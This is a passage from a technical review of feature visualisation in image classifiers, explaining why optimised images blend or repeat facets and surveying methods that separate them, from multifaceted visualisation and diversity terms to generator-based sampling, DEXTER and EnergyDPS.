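where β is a positive number. If β is large, this is close to whichever of a and b is larger, so the second facet adds almost nothing. If β is small, both facets contribute.

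| How the logit combines the facets | Pure facet | Even blend |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 1 | 1.414 |
| Second formula, β = 1 | 1.313 | 1.400 |
| Second formula, β = 5 | 1.001 | 0.846 |

The even blend is the best input until β reaches about 1.41. Above that, the best input leans towards one facet, and at β = 5 it consists almost entirely of that facet. The simple sum has one peak, the blend, so every search that climbs far enough ends there. At β = 5 there are two peaks, one nearly all red and one nearly all green, and which one a search reaches depends on the starting image.

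A real network has no setting called β, but thresholds can have a similar effect. Suppose each detector contributes only the amount by which its facet exceeds 0.5. The pure facet then scores 0.5 and the even blend 0.414. With a threshold of 0.2, the blend again scores higher, 1.014 to 0.8. Separate detectors therefore prevent blending only if a weak trace of a facet also counts for little.

The result also depends on the kind of limit. Facets compete for space as well as contrast, since a region filled with red pepper cannot also show a green one. If the limit is a + b ≤ 1, a simple sum gives every mixture the same score as either facet alone, so chance differences in the starting image can determine what appears where.

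### How the mixture forms in a real image

Optimising the logit for "bell pepper" does not determine which kind of pepper appears. Nguyen and colleagues suspected in 2016 that different areas of the image therefore develop into fragments of different kinds. Early hidden units respond only to small patches. If the noise in one corner is slightly reddish, the gradient there may strengthen red skin, while another corner develops green skin. Both changes raise the logit, and the search does not separately require them to fit together. When Nguyen and colleagues started from the average of several similar photographs instead of noise, they usually got an image of that one kind, which supports this explanation.

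Repeated fragments have a related cause. When the target is "ostrich", a single optimisation step can strengthen the ostriches already in the image and start new ones elsewhere. The gradient combines both changes, so the program makes them together. Once a head is complete, adding a second head in an empty area may raise the logit more than refining the first. This is why the earlier images show several ostrich heads without bodies.

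In preliminary runs, Nguyen and colleagues noticed that very strong smoothing produced a single blurred object in the middle of the frame. They used this observation to build a procedure called *center-biased regularization*. It starts with strong smoothing and large steps, then reduces both over three phases of 150 rounds each, while keeping the changes near the centre. Thirty more rounds sharpen only the middle of the image, and ten final rounds even out the sharpness. The resulting images had far fewer duplicates, though the procedure does not guarantee a single object. This result fits the explanation, since the broad shape is in place before fine detail can form elsewhere. However, it is not a very strict test, because the procedure also restricts where new fragments can form.

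A classifier's tolerance to position makes repetition easier. It has to recognise a pepper on either side of a photograph, so a fragment can raise the score almost anywhere. If it tolerated every arrangement of parts equally well, it would not constrain the layout at all.

Experiments on networks with exact symmetries show how tolerance can lead to averaging. In *On the Reconstruction of Training Data from Group Invariant Networks*, Elbaz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024) studied networks whose output does not change when the image is reflected or rotated in certain ways. They tried to recover training images by activation maximisation and by the weight equation. Both methods often drifted towards the average of an image's transformed copies. For a network unaffected by left-right reflection, this average is a digit laid over its mirror image, much like the two-headed horse. Reconstructions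 were worse for networks with more symmetries.

Elbaz and colleagues offer a partial explanation. If an image is already symmetrical, its gradient in such a network is symmetrical too, so a search that uses plain gradient steps can gain symmetry but never lose it. This doesn't explain why a search that starts from random noise, which has no symmetry, approaches the average, and they say the cause is still unclear. The weight equation worked much better when they generated the candidate images with an untrained convolutional network, which favours natural-looking pictures. On 50 digits with left–right symmetry, the average structural difference from the real images fell from 0.46 to 0.29. An ordinary classifier learns its tolerance only approximately, so its images may be less affected.

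An optimised image can also contain features of other classes, because optimising for "hartebeest" does not exclude features that the animal shares with an impala. For example, some of the images that Nguyen and colleagues optimised for "grocery store" in 2016 showed rows of produce, and the network labelled two of them "custard apple" and "fig" with more confidence than "grocery store". This was not necessarily an error, since training photographs of grocery stores also show rows of fruit that could have labels of their own. Even so, an image optimised for one class may mainly show another.

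### Starting halfway between two photographs

Nguyen and colleagues tested in 2016 whether blending is inevitable. If it were, a search that started from a mixture of two facets should keep the mixture. They had sorted the training photographs of a class by facet, and they picked two at random from different groups. They then made eight intermediate images that gradually fade from one photograph to the other, so the middle ones look like double exposures. They ran activation maximisation starting from every image in the series, with total variation and jitter as regularisers.

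For "ostrich", one photograph showed large heads against a blue sky and the other showed distant birds on a grassy plain. Each run produced one type of scene or the other, even when the starting image contained both. The search kept the general colours and layout of the facet but redrew the birds. It even produced several ostriches when it started from one of the original photographs.

The "fishing reel" series also separated into images of either a fisherman against water and sky or a fish on grass. However, the two starts nearest to the fisherman photograph led to a close-up of a reel, a more common facet, and the fisherman appeared only from the third start onwards. Nguyen and colleagues could not explain this. In the runs that kept the fish, the search added more fish and no reels, although the target was the reel class.

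The photographs for the pepper series showed two facets, a stuffed pepper and a pepper cut open, but the optimised images looked like whole peppers. Nguyen and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. The facets share so many details, such as shiny skin, that the starting image may not have guided the search strongly enough. The network may never have learned to associate stuffing with peppers. Or whole peppers may be so common in the training set that their basin of attraction is much larger, so that searches from many different starts end there.

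These results show that the best input for a class need not be a hybrid. At least for ostriches and fishing reels, a search that starts from an even mixture can reach an image dominated by one facet. This matches the two-facet example with β = 5, which has separate peaks, rather than the simple sum, where every start leads to the blend. Real networks therefore do not always add up the evidence for different facets as a linear classifier does.

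The experiment does not show that the search always settles on a single facet. Nguyen and colleagues illustrated only three classes, and they judged the results by eye without counting how often each outcome occurred. With the whole peppers, the search settled on one kind of object but still mixed colours within it. The repeated ostriches show that keeping to one facet does not prevent duplicates. Finally, each starting image came from real photographs and already had large areas of sky, grass or water, which gave the search a guide that it lacks when it starts from noise.

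### Why different random starts often give similar images

Even if a class has several peaks, different random starts often don't lead to different facets. Erhan and colleagues found that most random starts for a hidden unit led to roughly the same picture, and Nguyen and colleagues describe this in their survey as a common outcome for activation maximisation.

The two findings are compatible if random starts resemble one another more than they seem to. If the pixels of a noise image vary independently, with a typical deviation of 0.1 from the average, the mean of a block of 20 by 20 pixels deviates by only about 0.005, because the 400 deviations largely cancel out. Two noise images differ at almost every pixel, but after smoothing they are nearly the same flat grey. Runs from noise may therefore all begin in the same basin, even when other basins exist. Photographs of a blue sky and a grassy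 plain, by contrast, differ in the broad colours that smoothing preserves. This explanation is an inference from how noise and smoothing work, and the published comparisons do not test it directly.

Agreement between random starts is therefore weak evidence that a unit has only one preferred input. If ten runs all produce the same red and green hybrid, it may be the only peak, or every run may have missed the same other peaks. Starting from photographs of different facets is a better test because those starts differ in colour and layout.

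Even then, the starting image influences the result but does not determine it. When Nguyen and colleagues started the "ostrich" unit from an average of photographs that were mostly of wild dogs, cows and giraffes, the search still produced ostriches. Different starting images usually produced different facets for class units, but not for many hidden units in the sixth and seventh layers. The unit that seemed to combine a turtle with a scuba diver produced much the same turtle with goggles even from an average of human faces or of cars. Another unit in the sixth layer kept producing a mixture of a yellow dog and a bathtub.

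Starting from noise does not fully explain the blend in these hidden units. Each unit may add up evidence for several things, as in the sum a + b, so that its response has a single peak at an image that combines them. This explanation might not hold if the photographs used to make each starting image were poorly sorted.

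## Separating the facets of a class or unit

To get separate images of a red pepper and a green one, a researcher has to keep each search within a single facet. Some methods do this by choosing the starting image. Others switch off part of the network, or favour sets of images that differ from one another. These methods work best on class units, whose facets all belong to one concept. More recent methods split hidden units that respond to unrelated things.

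### Starting from an average of similar photographs

Nguyen and colleagues call their 2016 method *multifaceted feature visualization*. For a class such as "bell pepper", it has six steps:

1. Run the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the class through CaffeNet and record the activations in fc7, its last hidden layer. Each photograph now has a code of 4,096 numbers.
2. Reduce each code to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the codes vary most.
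3. Reduce the 50 numbers to 2 with t-SNE, a technique that places photographs with similar codes close together on a map.
4. Divide the map into 10 clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of 10 centres and moves the centres until the assignments settle.
5. For each cluster, average the 15 photographs nearest its centre, pixel by pixel.
6. Run activation maximisation for the class once from each of the 10 averages.

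The method differs from ordinary activation maximisation only in its starting image. Sorting by codes instead of pixels matters because two photographs of a red pepper may share few pixel values but still produce similar codes. Averages of 15 photographs worked better than single photographs or averages of 50, 100 or 200. A simple explanation for the result at 200 is that ten clusters of 1,300 photographs hold about 130 each, so an average of 200 would have to include photographs from outside a typical cluster.

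The average image is a blur that mostly preserves the colours and layout of the scene, and these may guide the search. Alternatively, the search may recover one of the photographs still faintly visible in the blur. Nguyen and colleagues found that the search often ignored the outlines in the blur. For example, a cheeseburger and a milk can both came out smaller than their averages suggested. This favours the first explanation, though they do not consider the question settled.

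For "bell pepper", the method produced separate images of red, yellow and green peppers, with the green ones in three settings. For "movie theater", it produced rows of seats facing a stage, and the outside of the building by day and by night. For "grocery store", it produced rows of produce in various colours, a scene with a cashier, and the shopfront. One facet for "bow tie" was cats wearing bow ties.

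Hidden units have no corresponding class to take photographs from, so Nguyen and colleagues used the 1,000 out of 50,000 that activated each unit most. Units in the first two layers had no noticeable facets. From the third layer on, the facets differed in rotation and colour, and in later layers also in the number and kind of objects.

Nguyen and colleagues believe that their images are more recognisable and have more natural colours than earlier ones, but they call this a "subjective judgement". They did not measure either quality or ask other viewers. They chose the classes for their comparison based on what earlier papers had shown, which limits cherry-picking, but picked many of the facet examples by hand. A year later, Olah and colleagues wrote in *Feature Visualization* that the method had had limited success.

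Starting from an average image also makes the results harder to interpret. If a green pepper appears on a cutting board, the board may be there because it raises the score or because it was in the average image and nothing removed it. The facet image alone does not show which explanation is correct.

Center-biased regularization, described in the previous section, deals with repeated objects rather than mixed facets. It enlarges the image from 227 to 272 and then 327 pixels across, and at these larger sizes it optimises only windows close to the centre. For "milk can", it produced a single can with no setting. When the same procedure started from an average that contained a blurred brown surface, it produced a milk can on a table. However, adding the centre bias to multifaceted visualisation brought no substantial improvement, perhaps because the averages already had one object in the middle.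 The bias also works against classes like "grocery store", whose photographs typically show rows of similar objects.

### Switching off part of the network

Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN*, separated facets without changing the starting image. They grouped the fc7 codes of a class into clusters, which they call styles. During optimisation, they let only the fc7 units that are active for the chosen style pass on a signal. (Olah and colleagues describe this as optimising for the centres of the clusters, but the paper itself describes masks.)

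Suppose the pepper logit is the sum of three fc7 units, for red skin, green skin and gloss. If the mask for the red style switches off the green unit, adding green skin no longer raises the score, so the search no longer favours images that mix the colours.

Masks can also select by position. When Wei and colleagues let through only one region of the last convolutional layer at a time, "terrier" gave a dog's head for every region, while "monastery" gave domes at the top, windows in the middle and doors at the bottom. They also used random masks to switch off half of the units in the two hidden layers before the output. Different masks produced different poses, species and scales, and changing the mask affected the style more than changing the random start. This fits the earlier finding that noise starts tend to lead to similar images.

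Nguyen and colleagues object that the published results show only two facets per class and still contain duplicated fragments. The masked network is no longer the classifier under study, so the finished image should be run through the full network, which may score it differently. Wei and colleagues also pulled the image towards patches of real photographs of the same class, so its colours are weak evidence of what the network has learned.

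### Rewarding images for being different

Olah and colleagues optimise several images at once and add a *diversity term* to the objective. For each image they compute a Gram matrix, which records how strongly each pair of channels in a layer responds at the same positions:

G(i, j) = Σ layer[x, y, i] · layer[x, y, j], with the sum running over all positions x, y.

The diversity term is the negative similarity of these matrices, added up over all pairs of images a and b:

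C = − Σₐ Σ_(b≠a) (Gₐ · G_b) / (‖Gₐ‖ ‖G_b‖)

Each matrix is written out as one long list, and the fraction is the cosine similarity of two such lists, which is 1 if they are proportional and 0 if they are orthogonal. The sum over positions discards where things are, so G changes little when a pepper moves across the frame but a lot when it changes from red to green.

The term can largely separate red from green for the unit in the previous section whose logit is a + b. This example assumes that red and green skin activate separate channels in separate parts of the frame. Two even blends have a combined logit of 2.83, but their Gram matrices are identical, so C is −2 (the sum counts the pair twice). One red and one green image have a combined logit of only 2, but C is 0. The pure pair therefore scores higher than the two blends once the weight on C exceeds about 0.41. Even then, each image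 in the best pair keeps a trace of the other colour, because a small trace raises the logit by more than it lowers the weighted C.

This unit has only one peak, the blend, yet the diversity term produces two different images. Diverse results can therefore show that a unit responds to several things, but not that it has separate peaks. Papers should report each image's activation with the image, since the diversity term may have lowered that activation to increase variety.

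Generating diverse images can correct a wrong idea of what a unit responds to. A single optimised image for one GoogLeNet unit showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes and one had upward curves, so the unit seemed to respond mainly to fur. Dataset photographs that activated the unit broadly confirmed this, and one of them showed a spoon with a fur-like texture and colour. Another unit turned out to respond to several types of ball.

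Optimising images to differ also creates artefacts. Olah and colleagues report that unrelated details such as eyes can appear, and that the images may differ in unnatural ways. In the ball example, they wanted footballs in one image and golf or tennis balls in another, but the diversity term did not separate them that cleanly. Sampling from a generator, which the next section covers, is another way to get variety.

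### Combining units and mapping a whole layer

A researcher can also mix units on purpose. Olah and colleagues added the objectives of a "black and white" unit and a "mosaic" unit and got a black and white mosaic. They also moved gradually from one unit to another by changing the weights on the two objectives, adding a small term to keep the objects lined up. These images show how units that are easy to interpret separately act together. But a layer has hundreds of units, and Olah and colleagues say they have almost no idea how to choose meaningful combinations.

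*Activation atlases* avoid this choice by showing combinations that occur in real photographs. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) ran a million ImageNet photographs through GoogLeNet and recorded the list of a layer's activations at one random position in each. They arranged these lists on a two-dimensional map, laid a grid over it and averaged the lists in each cell. For every cell, they optimised an image whose activations point in the same direction as the average. An atlas for the class "snorkel" contains separate pictures of ocean, underwater scenes and colourful masks.

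An atlas gives a much broader view than an image of one unit, but only of what the sampled photographs contain. It takes several minutes to several hours to compute, and it does not show how units combine to produce each picture. The grid size is somewhat arbitrary. Carter and colleagues warn that a badly chosen grid can hide important features in the averages, so an atlas can itself create blends. They also tried k-means and other clustering methods in place of the grid, but found the resulting images less interpretable.

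### Splitting a mixed unit

If a hidden unit responds to two unrelated things, each response may come from different units in the layer below. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) used this idea in *PURE* to sort the 100 images that activated a unit most. For each image, they calculated how much each unit in the layer below contributed to the activation, by multiplying the lower unit's activation by the rate at which the higher unit responds to it. They then used k-means to cluster the images by these contributions, usually into two groups.

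In the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50, most of the 2,048 units gained little from the split, but a few hundred separated clearly. One responded to both printed letters and orcas, and another to both badgers and the ketchup and mustard in hot dogs. Dreyer and colleagues used CLIP, a network that matches images with text, to measure how similar the photographs were within each group and across groups. By this measure, their groups were better separated than those from an earlier approach, *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023), which looks for directions in a layer's activations. A layer's activations also reflect things that don't affect the unit. For example, the photographs for a unit that responded to vegetation on the horizon differed in whether they contained boats or aeroplanes, so they seemed less alike in the layer's activations than they were in the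 features relevant to the unit.

PURE only labels photographs and leaves the original mixed unit in the network, so there is no separate unit to optimise an image for. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, built the separate units into the network. They looked for channels in a ResNet-50 that matter to two classes but depend on different channels in the layer below for each. They averaged the contributions from that layer over the photographs of each class and called the channel mixed if the cosine similarity of the two averages was under 0.5.

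One such channel, with a similarity of 0.47, responded to digital clocks and cauliflowers. Hesse and colleagues made two copies of the channel and removed from each the connections that mainly served the other class. A third channel corrected for the connections that both copies kept, so the network's output did not change. They then optimised images with MACO, the method that fixes the strength of every wave. The image for the original channel was a hybrid of clock parts and cauliflower. The images for the two copies showed each object more isolated, although a faint cauliflower pattern remained in the clock image.

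Across all the channels that met their criterion, the copy for the first class averaged 114% of the original activation on photographs of that class and −9% on photographs of the other. The copy for the second class averaged 125% on its own class and −21% on the other. This is good evidence that the hybrid came from the channel's mixed inputs, at least for clocks and cauliflowers. But Hesse and colleagues set the thresholds by hand, needed class labels to find the channels, and split each channel only in two.

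*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for labels. It clusters the contributions from the layer below, as PURE does, and then divides the unit's incoming weights among new subunits. If a lower unit clearly matters more to one cluster, that cluster's subunit gets all the weight from that lower unit. Otherwise all the subunits share it equally.

Suppose a mixed unit has weights of 2 from an "ears" unit, 2 from a "wheels" unit and 1 from a "gloss" unit. The animal subunit gets the weights 2, 0 and 0.5, and the car subunit gets 0, 2 and 0.5. A cat photograph that activates "ears" at 1 and "gloss" at 0.2 gives the original unit a value of 2.2. The subunits get 2.1 and 0.1, which add up to the same value, so the rest of the network works as before.

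The main alternative is a sparse autoencoder, which works on a whole layer at once. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach and colleagues, 2025) trained sparse autoencoders on layers of CLIP. It scored each unit by the average similarity of pairs of images, giving more weight to pairs in which both images activate the unit strongly. The best original unit in each layer scored 0.01, while the best autoencoder feature scored between 0.57 and 1.00, depending on the layer and the type and size of the autoencoder.

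In a user study with 1,000 questions, people chose which of two sets of images was more focused on one thing, and their choices matched the score 79% of the time. Agreement was 56% when the two scores were nearly equal and 94% when they were far apart. The gap between 0.01 and the autoencoder scores probably overstates how much the top images improved. The score rescales each unit's activations to run from 0 to 1, so an original unit that varies across all images gives considerable weight to unrelated ones, while an autoencoder feature is exactly zero for most of them. The figures are also for the best unit in each layer, not a typical one.

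An autoencoder only approximates the layer it replaces. Bağcı and colleagues measured how much this degrades DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. The table shows how similar each unit's top images are (coherence), ImageNet accuracy after the replacement, and how much of the variation in the original activations remains.

| Units | Coherence | Accuracy | Variation kept |
|---|---|---|---|
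| Original | 36.2 | 84.3% | 100% |
| Basic sparse autoencoder | 19.3 | 77.6% | 47.8% |
| JumpReLU autoencoder | 22.6 | 84.3% | 99.97% |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 56.9 | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 84.3% | 100% |

DUNE's results were also more consistent across runs, with an average similarity of 92% against 87% for the most stable autoencoder. But when vision-language models judged the top images, DUNE came second to a simpler factorisation method, which reduced accuracy to 78.3%. DUNE covers only certain types of layer, and because it splits each unit independently, subunits of different units may duplicate one another. These measurements used photographs, so they do not show that images optimised for the subunits would be free of blends.

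### Deciding where a mixture comes from

A hybrid image may come from the search or from the unit, and three checks help to tell them apart.

The researcher first runs the optimisation from different starting images, including noise and the averages of several clusters of photographs, and records the activation each run reaches. If the runs end in clean images of different facets, the mixture is not needed to activate the unit. If they all end in the same hybrid, the unit's activation probably has a single peak at that hybrid.

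Next, the researcher takes the real photographs that activate the unit most, crops them to the region that activates it, and clusters them. This shows whether the elements of the hybrid also activate the unit separately. A few hundred photographs are safer than the top nine, which may all show one facet.

Finally, each facet needs its own test. The researcher can cut out the object, place it on a plain background and measure the activation, then compare the contributions from the layer below, as Hesse and colleagues do. This comparison matters because things that look unrelated may share a feature. Dreyer and colleagues found a unit that responded to both dog ears and toy windmills, apparently because both contain triangles.

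| Different starts | Each facet on its own | Contributions from below | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate images | Activates the unit | Similar or different | The search blended facets that the unit accepts separately |
| Same hybrid | Activates the unit | Different | The unit is mixed and adds up its facets |
| Same hybrid | Activates the unit | Similar | The facets share a feature, such as a shape |
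| Same hybrid | Has little effect | Not needed | The unit detects the combination |

In the second row, the unit and the search both cause the hybrid. The unit responds to unrelated things, and the search puts them into one picture because the combination scores higher. There may be no real photograph that contains them together.

The checks can fall short, as they do for a unit in CaffeNet's sixth layer (fc6) whose optimised image looks like a turtle and a diver. As the previous section described, very different starting images lead to much the same result, which suggests that the hybrid comes from the unit itself. The photographs that activate the unit most included bells, human faces and trucks as well as underwater scenes. To find out what these have in common, Nguyen and colleagues used two methods to make heat maps of the pixels responsible. One method produced mostly noise, while the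 other highlighted outlines, including those of a metal bell, heads and car wheels.

They could not settle on an explanation. The unit may respond to a round outline that vaguely resembles goggles, to a mixture of objects, or to something that makes sense only together with many other units. Measuring its response to plain rings on an empty background, and to underwater scenes without round shapes, would test the first possibility. Comparing the contributions from the layer below for turtles and for wheels would help evaluate the second.

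The evidence is clearer for the GoogLeNet unit that responds to cats, foxes and cars. Optimisation with the diversity term produced all three, and the photographs that activate the unit also include both animal faces and car bodies. The photographs show that the mixture is not just a product of the optimisation, whose diversity term forces images to differ. Olah and colleagues conclude that single units are not necessarily the right parts of a network to interpret. They do not report contributions from the layer below, so the animals and cars could still share some less obvious feature.

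Carter and colleagues tested a suspected shared feature by checking whether it could change the classifier's output. In their atlas, one detector in GoogLeNet appeared to respond both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. When they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the top label changed to "great white shark". They tried ten patches of this kind, each on 1,000 photographs, and the label switched to the intended class in about two in five cases. As a control, they used patches of random noise to check that the effect did not come only from covering part of the original object.

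### How many facets to look for

Nguyen and colleagues set the number of clusters to ten by hand, and they call finding the true number an open question. Too few clusters may mix several facets in one starting average, while too many may separate photographs that differ only in background. They used the largest cluster to represent each class in their comparisons, but they note that a cluster may be large only because k-means could not divide it.

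K-means always returns as many clusters as the user requests. Dreyer and colleagues found units with three meanings, which two clusters could not separate properly. When they raised the number of clusters from two to five, the photographs within each cluster generally became more alike, but the clusters often moved closer together, which suggests that most units did not need the extra clusters. DUNE uses HDBSCAN, a clustering method that looks for dense groups and infers their number from the data. The number can therefore vary between units, but the result still depends on how many top activations the researcher includes and how dense a group has to be.

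Repeating the analysis with several settings can show which splits are stable, but the right number of facets also depends on what counts as a difference. CLIP separates dog ears from toy windmills because they look like different objects, while the unit that Dreyer and colleagues studied seems to respond to the same triangular shape in both. A person might see green peppers on a plant and on a cutting board as one facet, even if the network processes the two scenes differently.

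## Using learned generators to keep images realistic

Hand-written regularisers control local properties of an image, such as smoothness, but they don't stop the search from scattering pieces of pepper across it. A generator trained on photographs can supply the missing large-scale structure. The program then changes a short list of numbers, called a code, instead of the pixels, and the generator turns the code into an image.

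### Searching among codes instead of pixels

*Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) introduced this approach as deep generator network activation maximisation (DGN-AM). The generator learned to rebuild photographs from the 4,096 activations they produce in fc6, the sixth layer of CaffeNet. Each rebuilt image had to match the original pixels, produce similar activations in CaffeNet, and be classified as real by another network that was learning to tell rebuilt images from real ones.

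Activation maximisation then becomes

h* = argmax [a(G(h)) − R(h)]

where h is the code, G(h) is the generator's image and a is the activation of the target unit. R(h) is now a penalty on the code, in this case a small one on its length. The program follows the gradient back from the classifier, through the image and the generator, to the code. The weights of both networks stay fixed.

Optimising the generator's code instead of the pixels makes pixel changes more coherent. Suppose one entry of the code brightens two neighbouring pixels equally, and the classifier's gradient is 1 for the first pixel and −0.8 for the second. A step of size 0.1 taken directly on the pixels brightens the first by 0.1 and darkens the second by 0.08, and opposite changes like these start to produce static. A step of the same size on the code entry uses the sum of the two gradients, 0.2, so both pixels brighten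 by only 0.02. If the gradients were 1 and 0.8, both pixels would brighten by 0.18. The generator therefore weakens changes that push neighbouring pixels in opposite directions and strengthens those that push them in the same direction. In a real generator, one entry affects thousands of pixels and might move a pepper's outline and its highlights together.

A generator is also more restrictive than the weighted Fourier basis, which can still describe every possible image, so the noisy peaks remain. A generator that takes a code of 4,096 numbers can produce only a small part of the space of images with 155,000 numbers, and it cannot produce most static.

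Nguyen and colleagues still got repeated fragments when they used codes from CaffeNet's convolutional layers instead of fc6. The fc6 code summarises the whole image, whereas each entry in a convolutional code describes a small patch, so the search has to adjust patches separately without first fixing whether the image shows one robin or four. Convolutional codes are also much longer, which may make them harder to optimise.

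DGN-AM worked well for a network trained to recognise places instead of objects, which had nearly the same structure as CaffeNet. The images were worse for GoogLeNet and worse still for a 50-layer ResNet. This could be because the generator was built from CaffeNet, or because the gradient weakens in deeper networks. The method also produced poor images of human and animal faces, so a poor face does not show that the classifier represents faces poorly.

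### Drawing samples instead of seeking one maximum

DGN-AM images of one class resemble one another. For the "cardoon" unit, different random starts all led to a close-up of the plant against a green background, much like the photographs that activate the unit most. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, tried to get more variety by drawing samples from a distribution:

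p(x | class) ∝ p(x) · p(class | x)

Here p(x) says how common an image is among natural images, and p(class | x) is the classifier's probability. An image has to do well on both to appear often. The update has three parts:

x(t+1) = x(t) + ε₁ · ∂log p(x)/∂x + ε₂ · ∂log p(class | x)/∂x + noise

The first gradient moves the image towards realistic images of any kind, and the second moves it towards the class. The noise helps the search leave one kind of image and find another. Most versions of the method apply the update to codes instead of pixels. Nobody can write down a formula for p for natural images or their codes, so Nguyen and colleagues used a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to remove noise from its input. Its output minus its input points approximately towards more typical codes.

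The two-facet unit from the earlier sections, whose logit is a + b, shows why sampling can separate facets. A pure red or green pepper scores 1 and an even blend scores 1.414, so a search for the highest logit always ends at the blend. Now suppose that 1% of natural pepper images are even blends and that the rest are purely red or purely green. If the program draws images in proportion to p(x) · exp(γ · logit), where γ sets the classifier's influence, the proportion of blends depends on γ:

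| Classifier's influence γ | Blends among the samples |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% |
| 10 | 39% |
| 15 | 83% |

When the classifier has only a weak influence on the samples, nearly every sample shows one facet, and both facets appear equally often. Samples blend the two facets again when the classifier's influence is strong, even though the generator's learned model of what images look like has not changed.

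Maximising an objective that includes a good estimate of p(x) need not produce a blend either, but it would show only one facet. The penalty in DGN-AM is a crude substitute for p(x) because it favours short codes. If a red pepper has the code (1, 0) and a green one has (0, 1), the code halfway between them, (0.5, 0.5), has half the squared length of either, so the penalty favours the mixture. The generator might still turn that code into a plausible orange pepper.

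The samples became more varied. Cardoons appeared in settings closer to those of randomly chosen photographs. Samples for a hidden unit known as a face detector included human faces, dog faces and things that barely resemble faces, such as the windows of a house. Each image showed mainly one of these.

It is less clear that the noise was responsible. The version with the best images used noise of size 10⁻¹⁷, which is practically none, and larger amounts often made the images worse without making the search move faster between different images. Nguyen and colleagues credit the learned prior on codes, the only difference from DGN-AM in that comparison, though they judged the variety of the two methods' images by eye. The results therefore support using a better prior more than they support the sampling argument.

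A generator doesn't entirely prevent fooling images. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced the classifier with a network that writes captions, some images scored highly for a caption but were unrecognisable. They attribute this partly to how easily the captioning network is fooled.

### Searching for words with DEXTER

Later methods use diffusion models, which start with noise and remove it in steps to produce an image. Many of these models follow a text prompt. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) uses Stable Diffusion to generate images and searches for a prompt whose images a classifier assigns to a chosen class.

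The prompt is a sentence with blanks, such as "a picture of a … with … and …". BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, picks a word for each blank. The program optimises only a list of 768 numbers placed before the sentence, and these numbers influence which words BERT picks. Stable Diffusion generates an image from the completed sentence, and the classifier scores it. The gradient then passes back through all these steps to the 768 numbers.

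Picking a word is all or nothing, which normally leaves no useful gradient. DEXTER uses a standard approximation, the Gumbel-softmax, to provide one. This gradient was too weak in early runs, so Carnemolla and colleagues added a second objective. For each blank, the program records which word has had the best average score so far and trains BERT to favour it. Prompts with several blanks reached the target class in 12% of images without this objective and 75% with it.

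Carnemolla and colleagues tested the prompts on 30 ImageNet classes. Annotators had marked all five of the most important features as part of the object (core) for 15 of the classes, and as incidental (spurious), such as the surroundings of a dog sled, for the other 15. The table shows the average number of images, out of 100 per class, that the classifier assigned to the intended class.

| Source of the prompt | Classes with spurious features | Classes with core features |
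|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 43% | 86% |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41% | 79% |
| DiffExplainer, an earlier method | 33% | 48% |
| DEXTER | 63% | 88% |

For the core classes, DEXTER barely beat prompting Stable Diffusion with the class name alone. The classifier already labels Stable Diffusion's ordinary picture of a tiger as "tiger", so such a picture reveals little about what the classifier uses. DEXTER's search for extra prompt words matters more for the spurious classes, where the ordinary picture often doesn't get the class label and the extra words have to add what that picture lacks.

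In one study, 100 participants compared the generated images with regions of photographs that had activated a feature. They more often found a match in meaning or context for DEXTER, and in shape, colour or texture for DiffExplainer, which optimises a prompt that need not consist of real words. This suggests that a prompt made of words can easily specify a subject such as a harbor but can miss visual details that are hard to describe, such as a particular grain of wood.

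### The KL-minimal principle and EnergyDPS

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that text prompts are a bottleneck for this reason, especially for hidden features that have no name. They propose to explain a feature by how it changes the distribution of natural images. Let p be that distribution and s(x) the activation of the feature. They look for a new distribution q that stays as close as possible to p while its images activate the feature strongly enough on average:

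minimise KL(q‖p), subject to E_q[s(x)] ≥ m

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(q/p) over images drawn from q. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. E_q is the average over q, and m is the required activation. The solution is

q(x) = p(x) · exp(γ · s(x)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and γ takes whatever value is needed to reach m. This is the same weighting as in the pepper example. The formula follows from setting the derivative of KL(q‖p) − γ · E_q[s] to zero, which makes log(q/p) equal to γ · s plus a constant.

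An alternative is to keep only images whose activation is above a strict threshold. Zhou and colleagues prove that, for the same average activation, their solution is at least as close to p as the one a threshold gives. A strict threshold also tends to select images that only just pass it, and a small change in the threshold can replace many of them.

They also criticise methods that seek a single best image, because the most probable point of a distribution can be very unlike typical samples from it. For example, if 155,000 pixel values vary independently around grey, the most probable image is flat grey, yet practically every image drawn from the distribution is grainy. An image that maximises an objective may likewise resemble none of the images that normally activate the unit.

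The principle does not guarantee unmixed images. For the pepper unit with the logit a + b, no pure facet scores above 1. If m is 1.2, at least 48% of the samples must be blends, even if every other sample is a pure pepper. These blends result from how the unit adds its inputs, so even a perfect image prior could not remove them.

EnergyDPS applies the principle using a diffusion model that needs no prompt. At each step, the model estimates the finished image. The program measures the feature's activation on this estimate and moves the unfinished image slightly in the direction that raises the activation. The model then removes more noise, and the process repeats.

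Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on features that a variant of the sparse autoencoder had found in DINOv3, a recent vision model. They set each method to reach roughly the same activation, then showed four human raters four images for each of 100 randomly chosen features. The raters scored how clearly the images shared a meaning on a scale from 1 to 4. EnergyDPS averaged 2.92, compared with 1.95 for DiffExplainer and 1.92 for MACO, which optimises only the phases of an image's waves. The raters' descriptions also agreed somewhat more for EnergyDPS.

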